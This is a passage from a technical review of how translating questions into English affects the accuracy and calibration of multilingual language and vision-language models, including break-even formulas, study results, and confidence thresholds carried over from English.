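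Training then has two stages. The model first learns from examples of its own correct answers, some of which include a call to the translator. Next comes reinforcement learning, in which the model tries each question several times and earns a reward for each attempt:

$$r = \begin{cases} 1.1 & \text{right, with a useful translation} \\ 1 & \text{right, without translation} \\ 0.9 & \text{right, with a translation that wasn't useful} \\ 0 & \text{wrong} \end{cases}$$

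The differences in reward are small so that a right answer always matters most. The model called the translator more and more often when it was rewarded only for right answers, and too rarely when every call carried a fixed penalty.

Kang and Kim trained on maths problems in Arabic, Thai and Swahili and tested in ten languages, with GPT-4.1 as the translator. These are the results for Qwen3-4B:

| | Never translates | Always translates | Decides for itself |
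|---|---|---|---|
| Easy maths | 64.4% | 88.6% | 82.9% |
| Medium maths | 32.1% | 35.8% | 38.0% |
| Hard maths | 19.8% | 24.2% | 28.3% |
| Science questions | 63.5% | 72.9% | 68.4% |
| Average of the four tests | 44.9% | 55.4% | 54.4% |
| Easy maths, Zulu | 8.0% | 88.5% | 87.2% |
| Easy maths, Yoruba | 8.5% | 78.4% | 56.3% |
| Easy maths, Telugu | 66.7% | 81.9% | 68.0% |
| Easy maths, Korean | 89.6% | 90.9% | 86.7% |
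| Share of questions translated | 0% | 100% | 20% |
| Cost, relative to never translating | 1 | 2.02 | 0.93 |

The trained model got nearly all of the benefit of translation with a fifth of the translations, and at less than half the cost of translating everything, partly because its reasoning was also shorter. Whether it translated a question depended on more than the language. In Yoruba, it called the translator for 61% of the questions it could solve only with a translation and 23% of those it could solve without one.

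The trained model still missed many chances to gain from translating. In Telugu, always translating would have added 15 points, but the trained model gained only one. Its lead on the harder maths is at least partly due to its extra maths training, which the original model in the "always" column did not have. The same kind of reinforcement learning without a translator raised accuracy on hard maths from 19.8% to 23.0%, so a trained model that always translated might have matched or beaten the selective one.

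These tests also favor translation, because the training problems and science questions were originally in English and translating them mostly restores the original wording. The method hasn't been tested on questions about things like a Vietnamese road sign or a Korean clan name, where it is often better to leave the question untranslated. Nothing in the training signal is specific to text, though, so one could run a VLM on the original and translated versions of an image question and compute the same label.

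### When translation gains accuracy and when it loses

A simple calculation ties these results together. Let $a_D$ be the model's accuracy on the original questions and $a_E$ its accuracy on good English versions. Suppose a share $s$ of the translations is good enough and the model misses all the rest. Translation then raises accuracy only if

$$s\,a_E > a_D, \qquad \text{or} \qquad s > \frac{a_D}{a_E}$$

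The table applies this to models for which both accuracies are known or can at least be bounded. The required share is somewhat too high, since a model can still guess correctly or get the answer from the picture after a bad translation.

| Model and questions | Accuracy, original language | Accuracy, English | Share of translations that must be good |
|---|---|---|---|
| mUNITER, photographs, seven languages | 10.0% | 54.7% | 18% |
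| UC², photographs, seven languages | 29.4% | 55.2% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-VL (7 billion), maths and science with images, six Indian languages | 30.5% | 51.3% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, exams with images, Vietnamese | 92.4% | at most 100% | at least 92% |
| Qwen3-4B (text model), easy maths, Zulu | 8.0% | 95.7% | 8% |
| Qwen3-4B (text model), easy maths, Korean | 89.6% | 95.7% | 94% |

Even a poor translator would have improved mUNITER's accuracy in 2022, but Gemini 3 Pro would benefit only from one that almost never loses important information. Translation is therefore most promising for small models and for languages that a model handles badly. The same model may need it for Zulu but not for Korean.

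The content of a question affects both the share of good translations and the share required for translation to be worthwhile. Wordplay, local terms, names, and labels in the picture that match a word in the original question all lower the share of good translations. Accuracy in English also falls if the knowledge exists mainly in the original language, which raises the required share. On the French culture questions in *MultiNRC*, the text models averaged 31.7% in French and 26.7% on careful human translations into English. The required share is therefore above 100%, so no translator could have made switching to English worthwhile.

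The worse a model handles a language, the less accurate a translator has to be to help, but translators also tend to be worst in those languages. Duwal's method of comparing answers across languages lost accuracy in Yoruba because the translation was poor. With GPT-4.1 translating into English, Qwen3-4B's accuracy in Yoruba rose from 9% to 78%, so a good enough translator can now exist even for a language like this. But GPT-4.1 is a much stronger model than Qwen3-4B and also accepts images. An operator who can afford to send it every question for translation should first check whether it would answer them better itself.

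## What translating the question into English does to confidence

In translate-test, the model that answers receives only the English version of the question. The Swahili word "mbuzi" can mean a goat or a tool for grating coconuts. If a shopper uses it to ask the price of a grater and the translator writes "How much is the goat?", the English is fluent and shows no sign of a mistake. The model finds the goat on the stall's price list and may answer with 90% confidence. That confidence is justified for the English question but not for the question the shopper asked.

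The damage to calibration depends on how often this happens. Let $q$ be the share of translations that keep the meaning of the question, $a$ the model's accuracy on those, and $b$ its accuracy on the faulty ones. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = qa + (1-q)b$$

Suppose the model is calibrated in English, so that its mean confidence there is also $a$, and suppose a faulty translation doesn't change its confidence. Its overconfidence on translated questions is then

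$$a - \bigl[qa + (1-q)b\bigr] = (1-q)(a-b)$$

The invented model from the first section had an accuracy and a mean confidence of 84% in English. In Swahili, it was right 61% of the time with a mean confidence of 81%, so it was overconfident by 20 points. Suppose the model correctly answers 30% of the questions that were translated badly, slightly more than the 25% it would get by guessing among four options.

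Translation then gives more right answers than direct inference when $0.84q + 0.30(1-q) > 0.61$, which means $q$ must be above about 0.57. It lowers overconfidence only when $0.54(1-q) < 0.20$, which means $q$ must be above about 0.63. When $q$ is between 0.57 and 0.63, translation gives users more right answers but worse calibration than direct inference.

| Invented example | Direct inference | Translated, all faithful | Translated, 90% faithful | Translated, 60% faithful |
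|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 61% | 84% | 79% | 62% |
| Mean confidence | 81% | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| Overconfidence | 20 points | 0 points | 5 points | 22 points |
| AUROC | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Selective error at threshold 0.8 | 30% | 10% | 16% | 34% |

The last two rows also assume that faulty translations are equally common among the model's more and less confident answers. If so, translation errors harm ranking sooner than accuracy. With one translation in ten faulty, accuracy is still 18 points above direct inference, but AUROC is no higher. An operator could remove the average overconfidence by fitting a temperature on translated questions with known answers, but that wouldn't change how the answers rank by confidence.

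The distance between the two break-even values of $q$ is $(a - c_D)/(a-b)$, where $c_D$ is the model's mean confidence under direct inference. The distance is small in the example because the model's confidence barely falls in Swahili. If a model's confidence fell to 61% in Swahili, it would be calibrated there on average, and any faulty translations would make its calibration worse, even if translating still gave it more right answers overall.

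Nearly all translations must be faithful for translation to help models that already handle other languages well. The text models that Du and colleagues tested were 3.5 points less accurate in other languages than in English, and 1.6 points more overconfident. If a faulty translation lowers accuracy by 54 points, as in the example, translation would raise these models' accuracy only if at least about 94% of translations were faithful, and improve their calibration only if at least about 97% were.

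The assumption that confidence stays constant won't always hold. A translation that reads like nonsense may well make the model less confident. If mean confidence fell to 60% on faulty translations, translation would produce less overconfidence than direct inference once a third of the translations were faithful. The assumption is more realistic for errors like the one in the goat example, which leave a sensible English question.

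Under the same assumption, the added overconfidence equals the drop in accuracy from the English originals to the translated questions, so it can be estimated from accuracy alone. For example, in Kang and Kim's experiment, Qwen3-4B solved 96% of easy maths problems in English and 78% of the Yoruba versions after GPT-4.1 translated them into English. If its confidence stayed at the English level, translation errors alone would make it about 17 points more overconfident in Yoruba than in English.

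### When the English text is free of translation errors

*Choosing the Right Language Mode at Inference Time for Multilingual Reliability* measured what English does to confidence when no translator can introduce errors. It used two tests that already exist in both languages: the reading test Belebele, and science and maths questions from MMLU-ProX. Two text models, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, received the text in the original language, in English, or in both. The researchers took confidence from the probabilities of the options, after temperature scaling. These are the results for the languages with less training data:

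| Model and test | Languages | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, English | Accuracy, both | ECE, original | ECE, English | ECE, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, reading | Bengali, Afrikaans, Swahili | 66.3% | 86.6% | 79.9% | 10.7% | 8.6% | 10.9% |
| Qwen3, reading | Urdu, Yoruba | 46.0% | 85.4% | 81.7% | 9.4% | 6.5% | 9.3% |
| Qwen3, science | Bengali, Afrikaans, Swahili | 32.7% | 34.5% | 46.4% | 13.8% | 16.7% | 21.5% |
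| Qwen3, science | Urdu, Yoruba | 28.6% | 35.9% | 44.6% | 12.8% | 18.2% | 17.6% |
| Llama, reading | Bengali, Afrikaans, Swahili | 68.9% | 65.2% | 61.8% | 14.1% | 12.4% | 9.8% |
| Llama, reading | Urdu, Yoruba | 44.6% | 44.3% | 44.3% | 12.4% | 12.8% | 14.1% |
| Llama, science | Bengali, Afrikaans, Swahili | 25.6% | 35.2% | 31.6% | 13.1% | 10.4% | 11.7% |
| Llama, science | Urdu, Yoruba | 23.5% | 29.4% | 33.7% | 10.0% | 13.1% | 13.5% |

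On the reading test, translating the questions into English nearly doubled Qwen3's accuracy in Urdu and Yoruba and also improved its calibration. On the science questions, translation improved accuracy much less, and Qwen3's expected calibration error (ECE) rose. Giving the model both the original and the English version raised its accuracy further but left its ECE 5 to 8 points higher than with the original text. The researchers conclude that English support often improves accuracy but worsens calibration.

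The evidence for that trade-off is weaker than it appears from the ECE figures. On the science questions in Urdu and Yoruba, Qwen3's mean confidence exceeded its accuracy by 9.6 points with the original text, 8.4 with English and 10.7 with both. Overconfidence hardly changed because confidence rose about as much as accuracy did. ECE can still rise if calibration errors within individual bins grow. Chance alone produces such errors when each bin has few questions, and this group had only 92 test questions.

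The English condition also gives a rough idea of the noise, since a question's English text is the same whichever language it is paired with. On English science questions, Qwen3's ECE was 13.0% in the group of high-resource languages and 18.2% in the group with Urdu and Yoruba. The two groups should have received much the same English questions, so a five-point rise in ECE after switching to English is weak evidence that the switch harms calibration.

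On the reading test, Llama's accuracy stayed at 44% when the text changed from Urdu and Yoruba to English, but its mean confidence rose from 39% to 47%. It went from 5 points underconfident to 3 points overconfident.

But Qwen3's results are a better guide than Llama's, because something other than language seems to have affected Llama. The English text of the reading questions was the same in every group, and Qwen3 scored between 85% and 88% in all of them, while Llama's accuracy was 82% in the high-resource group and 44% in the group with Urdu and Yoruba. The prompt told the models to answer in the original language even when everything else was in English, which may have lowered Llama's accuracy. The averages may also include prompts that were only partly in English.

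### Translated requests in fifty languages

Yao and colleagues tested real translations, which contain errors. They had GPT-5.4 mini translate 1,000 voice assistant requests in each of 50 languages into English. Three vendors' text interfaces then picked the user's intent, and an application accepted any choice with a probability of at least 0.9.

When the model is right in both languages, the English version of a question clears the confidence threshold more often. Translating the questions into English nearly removed this lead. The table shows the lead and the results for Swahili. The counts of right and wrong accepted answers come from multiplying coverage by the share of accepted answers that were right or wrong.

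| | gpt-6-luna | Microsoft-Decision-1 | Perplexity Decider |
|---|---|---|---|
| English lead among requests right in both languages, original | 11.2 points | 11.7 points | 8.6 points |
| The same, translated | 0.8 points | 1.0 points | 1.4 points |
| Swahili coverage, original | 36% | 41% | 48% |
| Swahili coverage, translated | 58% | 72% | 76% |
| Swahili selective error, original | 5.8% | 5.2% | 4.0% |
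| Swahili selective error, translated | 7.1% | 4.8% | 6.1% |
| Right answers accepted per 1,000 Swahili requests, original | 339 | 389 | 461 |
| The same, translated | 539 | 685 | 714 |
| Wrong answers accepted per 1,000 Swahili requests, original | 21 | 21 | 19 |
| The same, translated | 41 | 35 | 46 |

With gpt-6-luna, translation led the application to handle about 200 more Swahili requests correctly per 1,000, and about 20 more incorrectly. That is a good trade if a mistake means playing the wrong song, but maybe not if it means sending money to the wrong person. The number of accepted errors also rose on Microsoft's interface, even though selective error fell slightly, because the application accepted more answers.

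Translation also left a gap between English and the other languages that isn't visible at the 0.9 threshold. Yao and colleagues gave each language its own threshold, chosen so that about 5% of accepted answers would be wrong. Without translation, the share of requests the application could accept was 17 to 19 percentage points higher for English than the average for the other languages. With translation, the gap was still 13.7 points for gpt-6-luna, 10.8 for Perplexity and 6.7 for Microsoft. This is consistent with some mistranslated requests receiving high confidence, because the application would need a stricter threshold to exclude them, which would also reject some right answers.

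Because the requests were originally in English, a translator could do unrealistically well by reproducing the original wording. About 18% of the translations matched it exactly, apart from case and punctuation. Yao and colleagues removed those matches and, in a separate check, looked at the half of the translations least like the originals. The gap at 0.9 shrank by a similar amount in both checks.

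They also had GPT-5.4 mini translate requests that native speakers had written in Swahili, Amharic, Hausa, Yoruba and Zulu, so there was no English original to recover. Accuracy rose from 84% to 89% on gpt-6-luna, from 70% to 92% on Microsoft's interface and from 81% to 91% on Perplexity's. Coverage rose by 18, 38 and 19 points respectively. Translation therefore helps even when the questions were not themselves translated from English, at least for short everyday requests. Exam questions have longer sentences and technical terms, which give a translator more chances to make mistakes.

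### Exam questions in African languages

*Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* tests this on school and university exam questions in 16 African languages. Professional translators had translated the questions into those languages, mostly from English, and the study used NLLB-200, an open translation model from Meta, to translate them into English. This raised the average accuracy of eight text models by 9 points and their average AUROC by 6 points.

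Confidence ranked the answers better after translation, but apparently no better than expected from the higher accuracy. Across the models and languages in the study, AUROC rises steadily with accuracy, by about 0.68 points per point on these exam questions. At that rate, the 9-point accuracy gain from translation would come with an AUROC gain of about 6 points, which matches the gain observed.

The study also compared English and African-language versions of questions that are equally hard in English. Without translation, AUROC was 18 points lower for the African-language versions than for the English ones. Translating them into English narrowed the gap only to 14 points. The models then read English in both cases, but one version had been translated into an African language and back. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from meaning lost in those two translations, and from machine-translated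 English that differs from the English the models learned from.

NLLB-200 dates from 2022, and a newer translator would probably lose less. On maths questions, where most answer options are numbers and a translator has less to get wrong, the AUROC gap without translation was about half as large as on the whole test. This is consistent with language, rather than subject matter, causing much of the gap.

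### Regional languages of Indonesia

Questions can also be translated into a language other than English. *Does System One Transfer?* (Fadli, Rusdah and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev, a closed text model from TypeSafe AI that returns a probability for each option, on regional languages such as Javanese, Buginese and Makassarese. Jev judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, or which of five emotions it expressed. Native speakers had translated all the sentences from Indonesian, so Fadli and colleagues could give Jev the Indonesian original as a perfect translation of the regional version.

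Jev was better calibrated in the regional languages than in Indonesian on both sentiment tests, contrary to a prediction registered before the test data were opened. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 3.6 points lower on one test and 2.0 points lower on the other. There was no clear difference for emotions. Jev's confidence fell roughly in step with its accuracy.

On both sentiment tests, using the Indonesian sentence raised accuracy, by as much as 37 points for Buginese, but worsened calibration, with Jev's overconfidence 2 to 4 points higher in Indonesian. The formula can't attribute the extra overconfidence to faulty translations, because the Indonesian sentences are the originals.

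The second prediction was that Jev's confidence would be worse at ranking its errors in regional languages, and the results supported it on all three tests. Fadli and colleagues measured ranking with the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). They sort the answers from most to least confident, compute the error rate among the first answer, the first two, the first three and so on, and average these rates:

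$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \text{error rate among the } k \text{ most confident answers}$$

Lower is better. AURC was 0.058 and 0.039 higher in the regional languages for sentiment and 0.090 higher for emotions.

However, AURC also depends on accuracy. Even if every right answer ranks above every wrong one, AURC is about 0.005 for a model that is right 90% of the time and 0.050 for one that is right 70% of the time. This difference of 0.045 is as large as some of those that Fadli and colleagues found, and Jev was less accurate in the regional languages. An operator who accepts only confident answers will see more errors among them in Buginese than in Indonesian, partly because Jev makes more errors in Buginese overall.

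Accuracy was much lower with machine translation than with the human originals. Fadli and colleagues used a small version of NLLB-200 to translate the regional sentences into Indonesian, and accuracy fell in 6 of 13 combinations of test and language. Translation helped accuracy most in Buginese, the language that both the translator and Jev handled worst, but machine translation added only 11.7 points there, compared with 37.2 for the human original. If Jev's confidence were as high after machine translation as on the originals, its overconfidence in Buginese would be about 25 points greater.

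### Reasoning in English about the original question

When a model reasons in English about the original question, "mbuzi" remains ambiguous instead of turning into a goat.

*Estimating Uncertainty from Reasoning* (Alfarano, Bacciu and colleagues, 2026) compared nine ways of estimating uncertainty in text models that reason at length before answering, across 22 languages. When the models reasoned in English about questions in low-resource languages, the estimates improved substantially, and the gap between low- and high-resource languages closed. Measures based on token probabilities worked best for smaller models, while larger models' own stated uncertainty worked best for them.

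Alfarano and colleagues conclude that models mostly understand low-resource languages, and that their confidence becomes unreliable when they have to write in them. Answering a Swahili question in Swahili requires both understanding the question and writing the reasoning. Changing only the language of the reasoning made confidence more reliable. If poor understanding were the cause, this change wouldn't have helped, because the question was still in Swahili.

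In two other studies, models also held information about their own errors that didn't depend on their writing in the language. Datta and colleagues could detect many of a model's wrong answers about capitals from its activations in Bengali and Urdu, even though it got most of the questions wrong in those languages. Kyriakou and colleagues found that a probe trained on French answers also worked in Spanish and Russian.

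But in some cases, understanding the question must be at least as big a problem as writing in the language. In *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, models answered with only the letter of an option, so they didn't have to write in the African language. Their confidence still separated right answers from wrong ones far less well than in English, with an AUROC of 60% compared with 82%. Qwen3-4B solved 8% of easy maths problems in Zulu and 88% after they were translated into English, so it probably didn't understand much of the Zulu text. Fabbri and colleagues also found that telling models to reason in English barely changed their accuracy on local maths problems, while giving them the questions in English helped a lot for Spanish and Chinese.

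These results are compatible if the balance depends on the model and the language. A large model that understands Swahili well may only need to reason in English, while a small model that knows little Zulu needs the question translated for it. The method also matters, since Alfarano and colleagues elicited long reasoning, where difficulty writing in a language can do much more harm than it can in a single-letter answer.

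Higher accuracy may also explain part of the improvement. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* points out that the study by Alfarano and colleagues holds accuracy constant within each language but not between languages. A difference between languages may therefore reflect easier questions as well as better uncertainty estimates.

Reasoning in English could be the wrong choice for questions that depend on local knowledge. Xue and colleagues found that models' confidence on questions about particular countries was most reliable when the questions were in the country's language. But Jiang and colleagues found that models' stated confidence was slightly better calibrated when language-specific questions were translated into English, although their answers were less accurate. The best language for calibration can therefore differ from the best language for accuracy, even on the same questions.

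### Passing doubt about the translation on to the answer

A translator often has some evidence that a translation might be wrong, but in a simple pipeline the answering model never receives it. The application could add it afterwards. If $t$ is the probability that the translation is faithful and $c$ the model's confidence in its answer to the English question, the chance that the user gets a right answer is

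$$c' = t\,c + (1-t)\,b$$

Suppose the model is 90% confident and gets 30% of mistranslated questions right. With a reliable translation ($t = 0.95$), the combined confidence is 0.87. With a doubtful one ($t = 0.5$), it is 0.60, so an application with a confidence threshold of 0.8 would pass the question to a person.

Unlike a fitted temperature, a separate $t$ for each question can improve the ranking of answers, because two answers with the same $c$ can then have different final confidence. In the invented example where 90% of translations are faithful, a perfect detector of faulty translations would raise the AUROC from 0.63 to 0.76. A single value of $t$ for all Swahili questions would correct only the average confidence.

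Estimating $t$ is the difficult part. In *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues*, Marashian, Palmer and von der Wense (2026) tested whether language models can identify which parts of their own translations are wrong. Aya 23 and Llama 3 (70 billion parameters) had translated English text into Chinese, Czech, Hindi, Japanese and Russian, and people had marked the errors. The study compared the models' token probabilities and entropy with five kinds of stated confidence, such as a number for each word or a list of doubtful passages.

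No method worked well. Each was scored with F1, which is 1 if a method flags all the wrong parts and nothing else, and low if it misses errors or raises many false alarms. The average F1 for each method and model ranged from 0.10 to 0.17, compared with 0.04 to 0.06 for random flags. Token probabilities have the same problem here as with "cassava" and "manioc", because a good translation could often use a synonym instead.

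Entropy was well calibrated, with an average ECE of 5% to 6%, but that was easy to achieve when most words were right, and entropy flagged few of the errors. Stated confidence was almost uncorrelated with the internal measures, so they might flag different errors and work better in combination, though the study didn't test this.

The results also apply only partly to translate-test, because both models are old and translated out of English, while translate-test translates into it. A model that writes poor Hindi may make grammatical errors that it can't detect. When a model translates from Hindi, its English will usually be grammatical, and the errors come from misunderstanding the source. Many wording errors also don't change the answer to a question, so an operator needs to detect only the few that do.

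Checking a translation by translating it back has a similar problem. For another experiment, Yao and colleagues translated the instructions and option descriptions into 50 languages. A second language model compared the back-translations with the English and judged that 5.8% had changed in meaning. But the interface didn't then accept detectably fewer requests in the languages with worse scores. A translation's quality score may therefore be a poor predictor of how the translation will affect the model's confidence.

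Disagreement between direct inference and translate-test is another reason to doubt an answer. The application can send the model both the original question and its translation, and assign higher confidence if the answers match. In the invented example with 90% faithful translations, direct inference is right 61% of the time and translate-test 79%. If errors were independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, the translated answer would be right about 95% of the time when the two answers agree and 62% when they don't. The real difference would be smaller, because a question that is hard in Swahili tends to be hard in English too. The method requires two calls per question but uses only the answer text, so it works on closed models.

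Duwal's method of comparing answers in several languages uses the same idea, and it lost accuracy in Yoruba, where translation was poor. When translation is poor, answers often disagree only because the translation failed, and withholding the answer then discards a direct answer that may have been correct.

*Choosing the Right Language Mode* includes a related method that needs access to the model's layers. The model first answers the original question. It then answers again with both the original and the English text if its confidence $c_{\text{final}}$ is low, or if an average over its best-calibrated layers favours a different answer with high confidence $c_{\text{layers}}$:

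$$c_{\text{final}} < \tau_1 \quad \text{or} \quad \bigl(\hat{y}_{\text{final}} \ne \hat{y}_{\text{layers}} \ \text{and}\ c_{\text{layers}} \ge \tau_2\bigr)$$

On the reading test, this sent 20% of Llama's questions in high-resource languages to the second step and 84% of those in Urdu and Yoruba. In 10 of 12 combinations of model, test and language group, ECE was lower than when the model answered only the original question, in several cases by half. Both exceptions were Qwen3 on the reading test. In Urdu and Yoruba, its ECE rose from 9.4% to 13.2% even though its accuracy rose from 46% to 71%, the only accuracy gain clearly larger than chance.

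This method uses the model's uncertainty about the original question to decide when to add English. It can't detect a faulty translation, but this didn't matter here because the English text came from the tests themselves. Keeping the original next to the translation might still help with real translations, since a model given both "mbuzi" and "goat" could pick up the other meaning of "mbuzi".

### What an image might change

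All of these measurements come from text models. A VLM also has the picture, which can expose a bad translation. If a shopper photographs a coconut grater and the question is mistranslated as "How much is the goat?", the model could lower its confidence because the photo contains no goat, or even infer what the shopper meant. Faulty translations would then do less harm than the formula predicts.

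VLMs may not reliably detect that a mistranslated question doesn't fit the picture. Such a question often has a false premise, and Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged only 5.8 out of 10 on false-premise questions in English in the test by Faraz and colleagues. If the model accepts the premise and answers anyway, its confidence may be as high as for a question that fits the picture.

Text inside the picture creates another problem if the pipeline translates only the question. *Choosing the Right Language Mode* tested the closest text-only equivalent by translating the question but not the passage that contains the answer. This didn't work well, and the researchers think the language mismatch made it harder for the models to connect the question with the evidence. A VLM with the same difficulty would not necessarily be less confident.

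Translation also can't correct errors in seeing. If a VLM is overconfident by $O_E$ points on English questions about images, it brings that overconfidence along, and after translation the total is

$$O_E + (1-q)(a-b)$$

For a small VLM, translation may still be the better choice. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL answered 51% of Swastik R's maths and science questions correctly in English and 31% in six Indian languages. A language model checked a sample of that test's translations out of English and found 81% faithful. If translations into English were equally faithful, and the VLM got 25% of questions right after a faulty one, translation errors would add about 5 points of overconfidence, compared with the 10 to 21 points estimated earlier for direct inference.

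In this estimate, translation would add less overconfidence than direct inference as long as at least about 60% of the translations were faithful, even if direct inference added only 10 points. Such a model may already be overconfident by 30 or more points in English, and translation would not reduce that. For a strong VLM, translation can add more overconfidence than direct inference. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on Vietnamese exams fell by about 4 points after translation, and unless its confidence fell too, its answers became overconfident.

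## Confidence thresholds set in English and used in other languages

An application may accept only answers above a confidence threshold, or block messages that a model rates as harmful with enough confidence. Choosing the threshold requires labelled questions, which are easiest to find in English, so the easiest approach is to choose it in English and use it for every language. If confidence falls less than accuracy in another language, the threshold lets through more errors than intended. Researchers have tested this practice only with text, though some of the models they tested also accept images.

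### Models built to return probabilities

A decision model is a language model fine-tuned to return a probability for each option of a question. TypeSafe AI introduced the category in September 2026 with Jev, according to *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026). Jev doesn't write text, as *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) notes, and it returns much the same kinds of answer as OpenAI's gpt-6-luna.

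Brom and Weigang (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, define such a model as a function of a situation $s$ (such as a customer's message), a question $q$ and any number of options $o_1, \dots, o_k$:

$$f(s, q, o_1, \dots, o_k) = (p_1, \dots, p_k), \qquad \sum_{j=1}^{k} p_j = 1$$

Developers can also read option probabilities from an ordinary language model, but its training doesn't require those probabilities to match how often the model is right. The makers of Jev and of the open decision model Laya say they train their models to meet this requirement. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) reports that Jev's option probabilities were well calibrated on 37 datasets, though its performance dropped in low-resource languages.

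### A 95% threshold in thirteen other languages

Du and colleagues tested 25 of the 27 top open models on the Decision Index, a leaderboard whose public tests are all in English. The models have 26 to 57 billion parameters, and most are versions of Gemma 4 or Qwen3.8. They answered parallel items in 14 languages, on tasks such as exam questions, choosing a software tool and spotting harmful requests. Every model was less accurate in every other language than in English. On average, accuracy fell by 3.5 points and confidence by only 1.8.

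For each model, the researchers found the lowest threshold at which 95% of the accepted English answers were right, then used it unchanged in the other languages. The last column shows how many answers a model could accept in each language if the threshold were strict enough to restore 95% accuracy among them.

| Language | Change in accuracy | Change in confidence | Accuracy of accepted answers, English threshold | Answers accepted, own threshold |
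|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0 | 0 | 95% | 85% |
| German | −1.7 points | −0.9 points | 93.6% | 80% |
| Arabic | −4.1 points | −1.8 points | 92.4% | 72% |
| Thai | −5.0 points | −2.4 points | 91.8% | 67% |
| Swahili | −7.3 points | −3.9 points | 90.6% | 62% |
| Tamil | −7.8 points | −5.0 points | 90.0% | 60% |
| Average of the 13 | −3.5 points | −1.8 points | 92.6% | 73% |

The share of wrong answers among those accepted was 5% in English and 10% in Tamil, even though the threshold accepted fewer answers in Tamil. Restoring 95% accuracy among accepted Tamil answers requires a stricter threshold. Out of 1,000 Tamil questions, the English threshold accepts about 800 answers, of which 80 are wrong, while the stricter one accepts about 600, of which 30 are wrong. The stricter threshold therefore avoids 50 errors but rejects 150 more correct answers. This is partly because confidence ranks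 answers less well in Tamil, with an AUROC of 85.3% compared with 89.5% for the same questions in English.

The Swahili figures may overstate the effect of language. Accuracy on one test, which asks whether a text is toxic, fell by 37 points in Swahili. *XDecideBench* (Šuppa and Kopčan, 2026) lists the test's Swahili texts as having no aligned English version. It also reports that annotators elsewhere often disagree with the English ones about how toxic the same text is. If different texts or labels caused that drop, they could account for about 2 of the 7.3 points.

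### How many labelled answers a new threshold needs

An operator who wants a separate threshold for Tamil has to collect Tamil questions with known answers. Using 50 such questions per language, Du and colleagues reached an average accuracy of 93.7% on the remaining questions. The average was 94.7% with 200 questions per language and 94.9% with 500.

Those are averages over many random samples, but an operator has only one. When Yao and colleagues fitted their separate 5% thresholds on half the requests in each language, errors on the other half averaged 5.1% to 5.2% but exceeded 5% about half the time.

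Brom and Weigang found the same weakness even when the language did not change. Thresholds set where the observed accuracy reached the target missed that target in 147 of 190 tests. Thresholds set with a method called Learn then Test met it in all 190. This method accepts a threshold only if a statistical test shows that the error rate is low enough, which usually means a stricter threshold and fewer accepted answers.

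Temperatures fitted in English carry over somewhat better than thresholds. Among the 21 models based on Gemma 4 or Qwen3.8, an English temperature lowered the average ECE in other languages from 4.2% to 3.0%. A temperature fitted on 500 questions in the language itself lowered it to 2.4%. Fitting on only 50 such questions lowered it to 3.7%, and about 100 were needed to match the English temperature. However, for two models based on Qwen3.5, the English temperature raised ECE from 4.8% to 13.6%, so an operator still needs some labelled answers in the other language to check that the English temperature hasn't made calibration worse.

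### The base model matters more than the leaderboard

Du and colleagues also estimated what drives the differences between models and languages. Language explained 60% of the variation in accuracy loss. The base model explained 34%, mainly because some base models do badly in particular languages, and differences among models with the same base explained only 3%. For the growth in overconfidence, language explained 42% of the variation, the base model 20%, and differences among models with the same base 22%.

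The loss of accuracy can depend heavily on the base model. In Tamil, the eight Qwen3.8 models lost an average of 15.4 points, while the 13 Gemma 4 models lost 4.0. In German, neither group lost more than two points. The weakness in Tamil came from the base model, since Qwen3.8 lost 21.4 points there before any decision training.

Further training helped somewhat. When Du and colleagues trained Qwen3.8, replacing a third of the 24,000 English examples with Tamil ones reduced its accuracy loss from 19.6 to 11.9 points. Training barely changed Gemma 4's accuracy loss but made its confidence follow accuracy more closely. Its overconfidence grew by 3.0 points before training and by 1.1 points after training on all 14 languages. With label smoothing, which Huang and colleagues found helpful after instruction tuning, it grew by 1.8 points, but that difference is within the noise between runs.

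These weaknesses don't show up on an English leaderboard. The model ranked 17th on the Decision Index was the most accurate across the 14 languages, and its overconfidence grew by only 0.1 points outside English. The model ranked second on the index fell to 13th.

Šuppa and Kopčan ran into the same problem with 11 decision models, most of them available through online services. They scored each model against a reference that knows nothing about the question, such as equal probabilities for all options:

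$$\text{Brier skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{Brier score of the model}}{\text{Brier score of the reference}}$$

A perfect model scores 1, and one no better than the reference scores 0. Microsoft-Decision-1 was the best model on the English version of the reading test Belebele. On the Burmese version it scored 0.34, while Jev scored 0.81. Five groups of parallel tests gave 232 combinations of test and language, and in 56 of them another model clearly beat the one that was best in English.

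### Who translated the test

A machine-translated test can make an English threshold look safer than it is. In the paired control by Du and colleagues, models scored higher on a language model's translation than on a human one in all 23 comparisons, though only 12 of the differences were individually statistically significant. On XNLI, which tests whether models can tell if one sentence follows from another, average accuracy was 81.2% with the human translation, 87.1% with the language model's and 91.2% in English.

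The choice of translator affected overconfidence too. On Tamil reading questions, the models were overconfident by 3.9 points with the human translation and 0.6 with the machine translation. On Vietnamese XNLI, they were overconfident by 8.2 points with the human translation and 2.4 with the machine translation.

Language models translated 21% of the non-English items in the main comparison. Accuracy on those items was 0.6 points lower than in English, and overconfidence didn't grow. On the human-translated items, accuracy was 4.1 points lower and overconfidence grew by 1.9 points. The two sets contain different tasks and languages, so comparing them doesn't isolate the translator's effect as the paired control does, but together the results suggest that the average accuracy drop of 3.5 points is an underestimate.

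Human translations could also be harder because they contain more mistakes, a possibility the paired control can't rule out. Those mistakes would make the test less fair without making it more realistic.

### More errors on one task, fewer answers on another

Averaging over many tasks hides two opposite ways a threshold can fail. Šuppa and Kopčan set thresholds on 250 English decisions per task, aiming for 5% errors among accepted answers. One task was XNLI, and the other was MASSIVE, in which the model picks the intent behind a voice-assistant request from 60 options. They then applied the thresholds to 500 decisions per task in each of 12 languages. The European group below is German, Spanish, French and Russian, plus Chinese. The last group is Hindi, Swahili, Thai and Urdu, which have much less text on the web.

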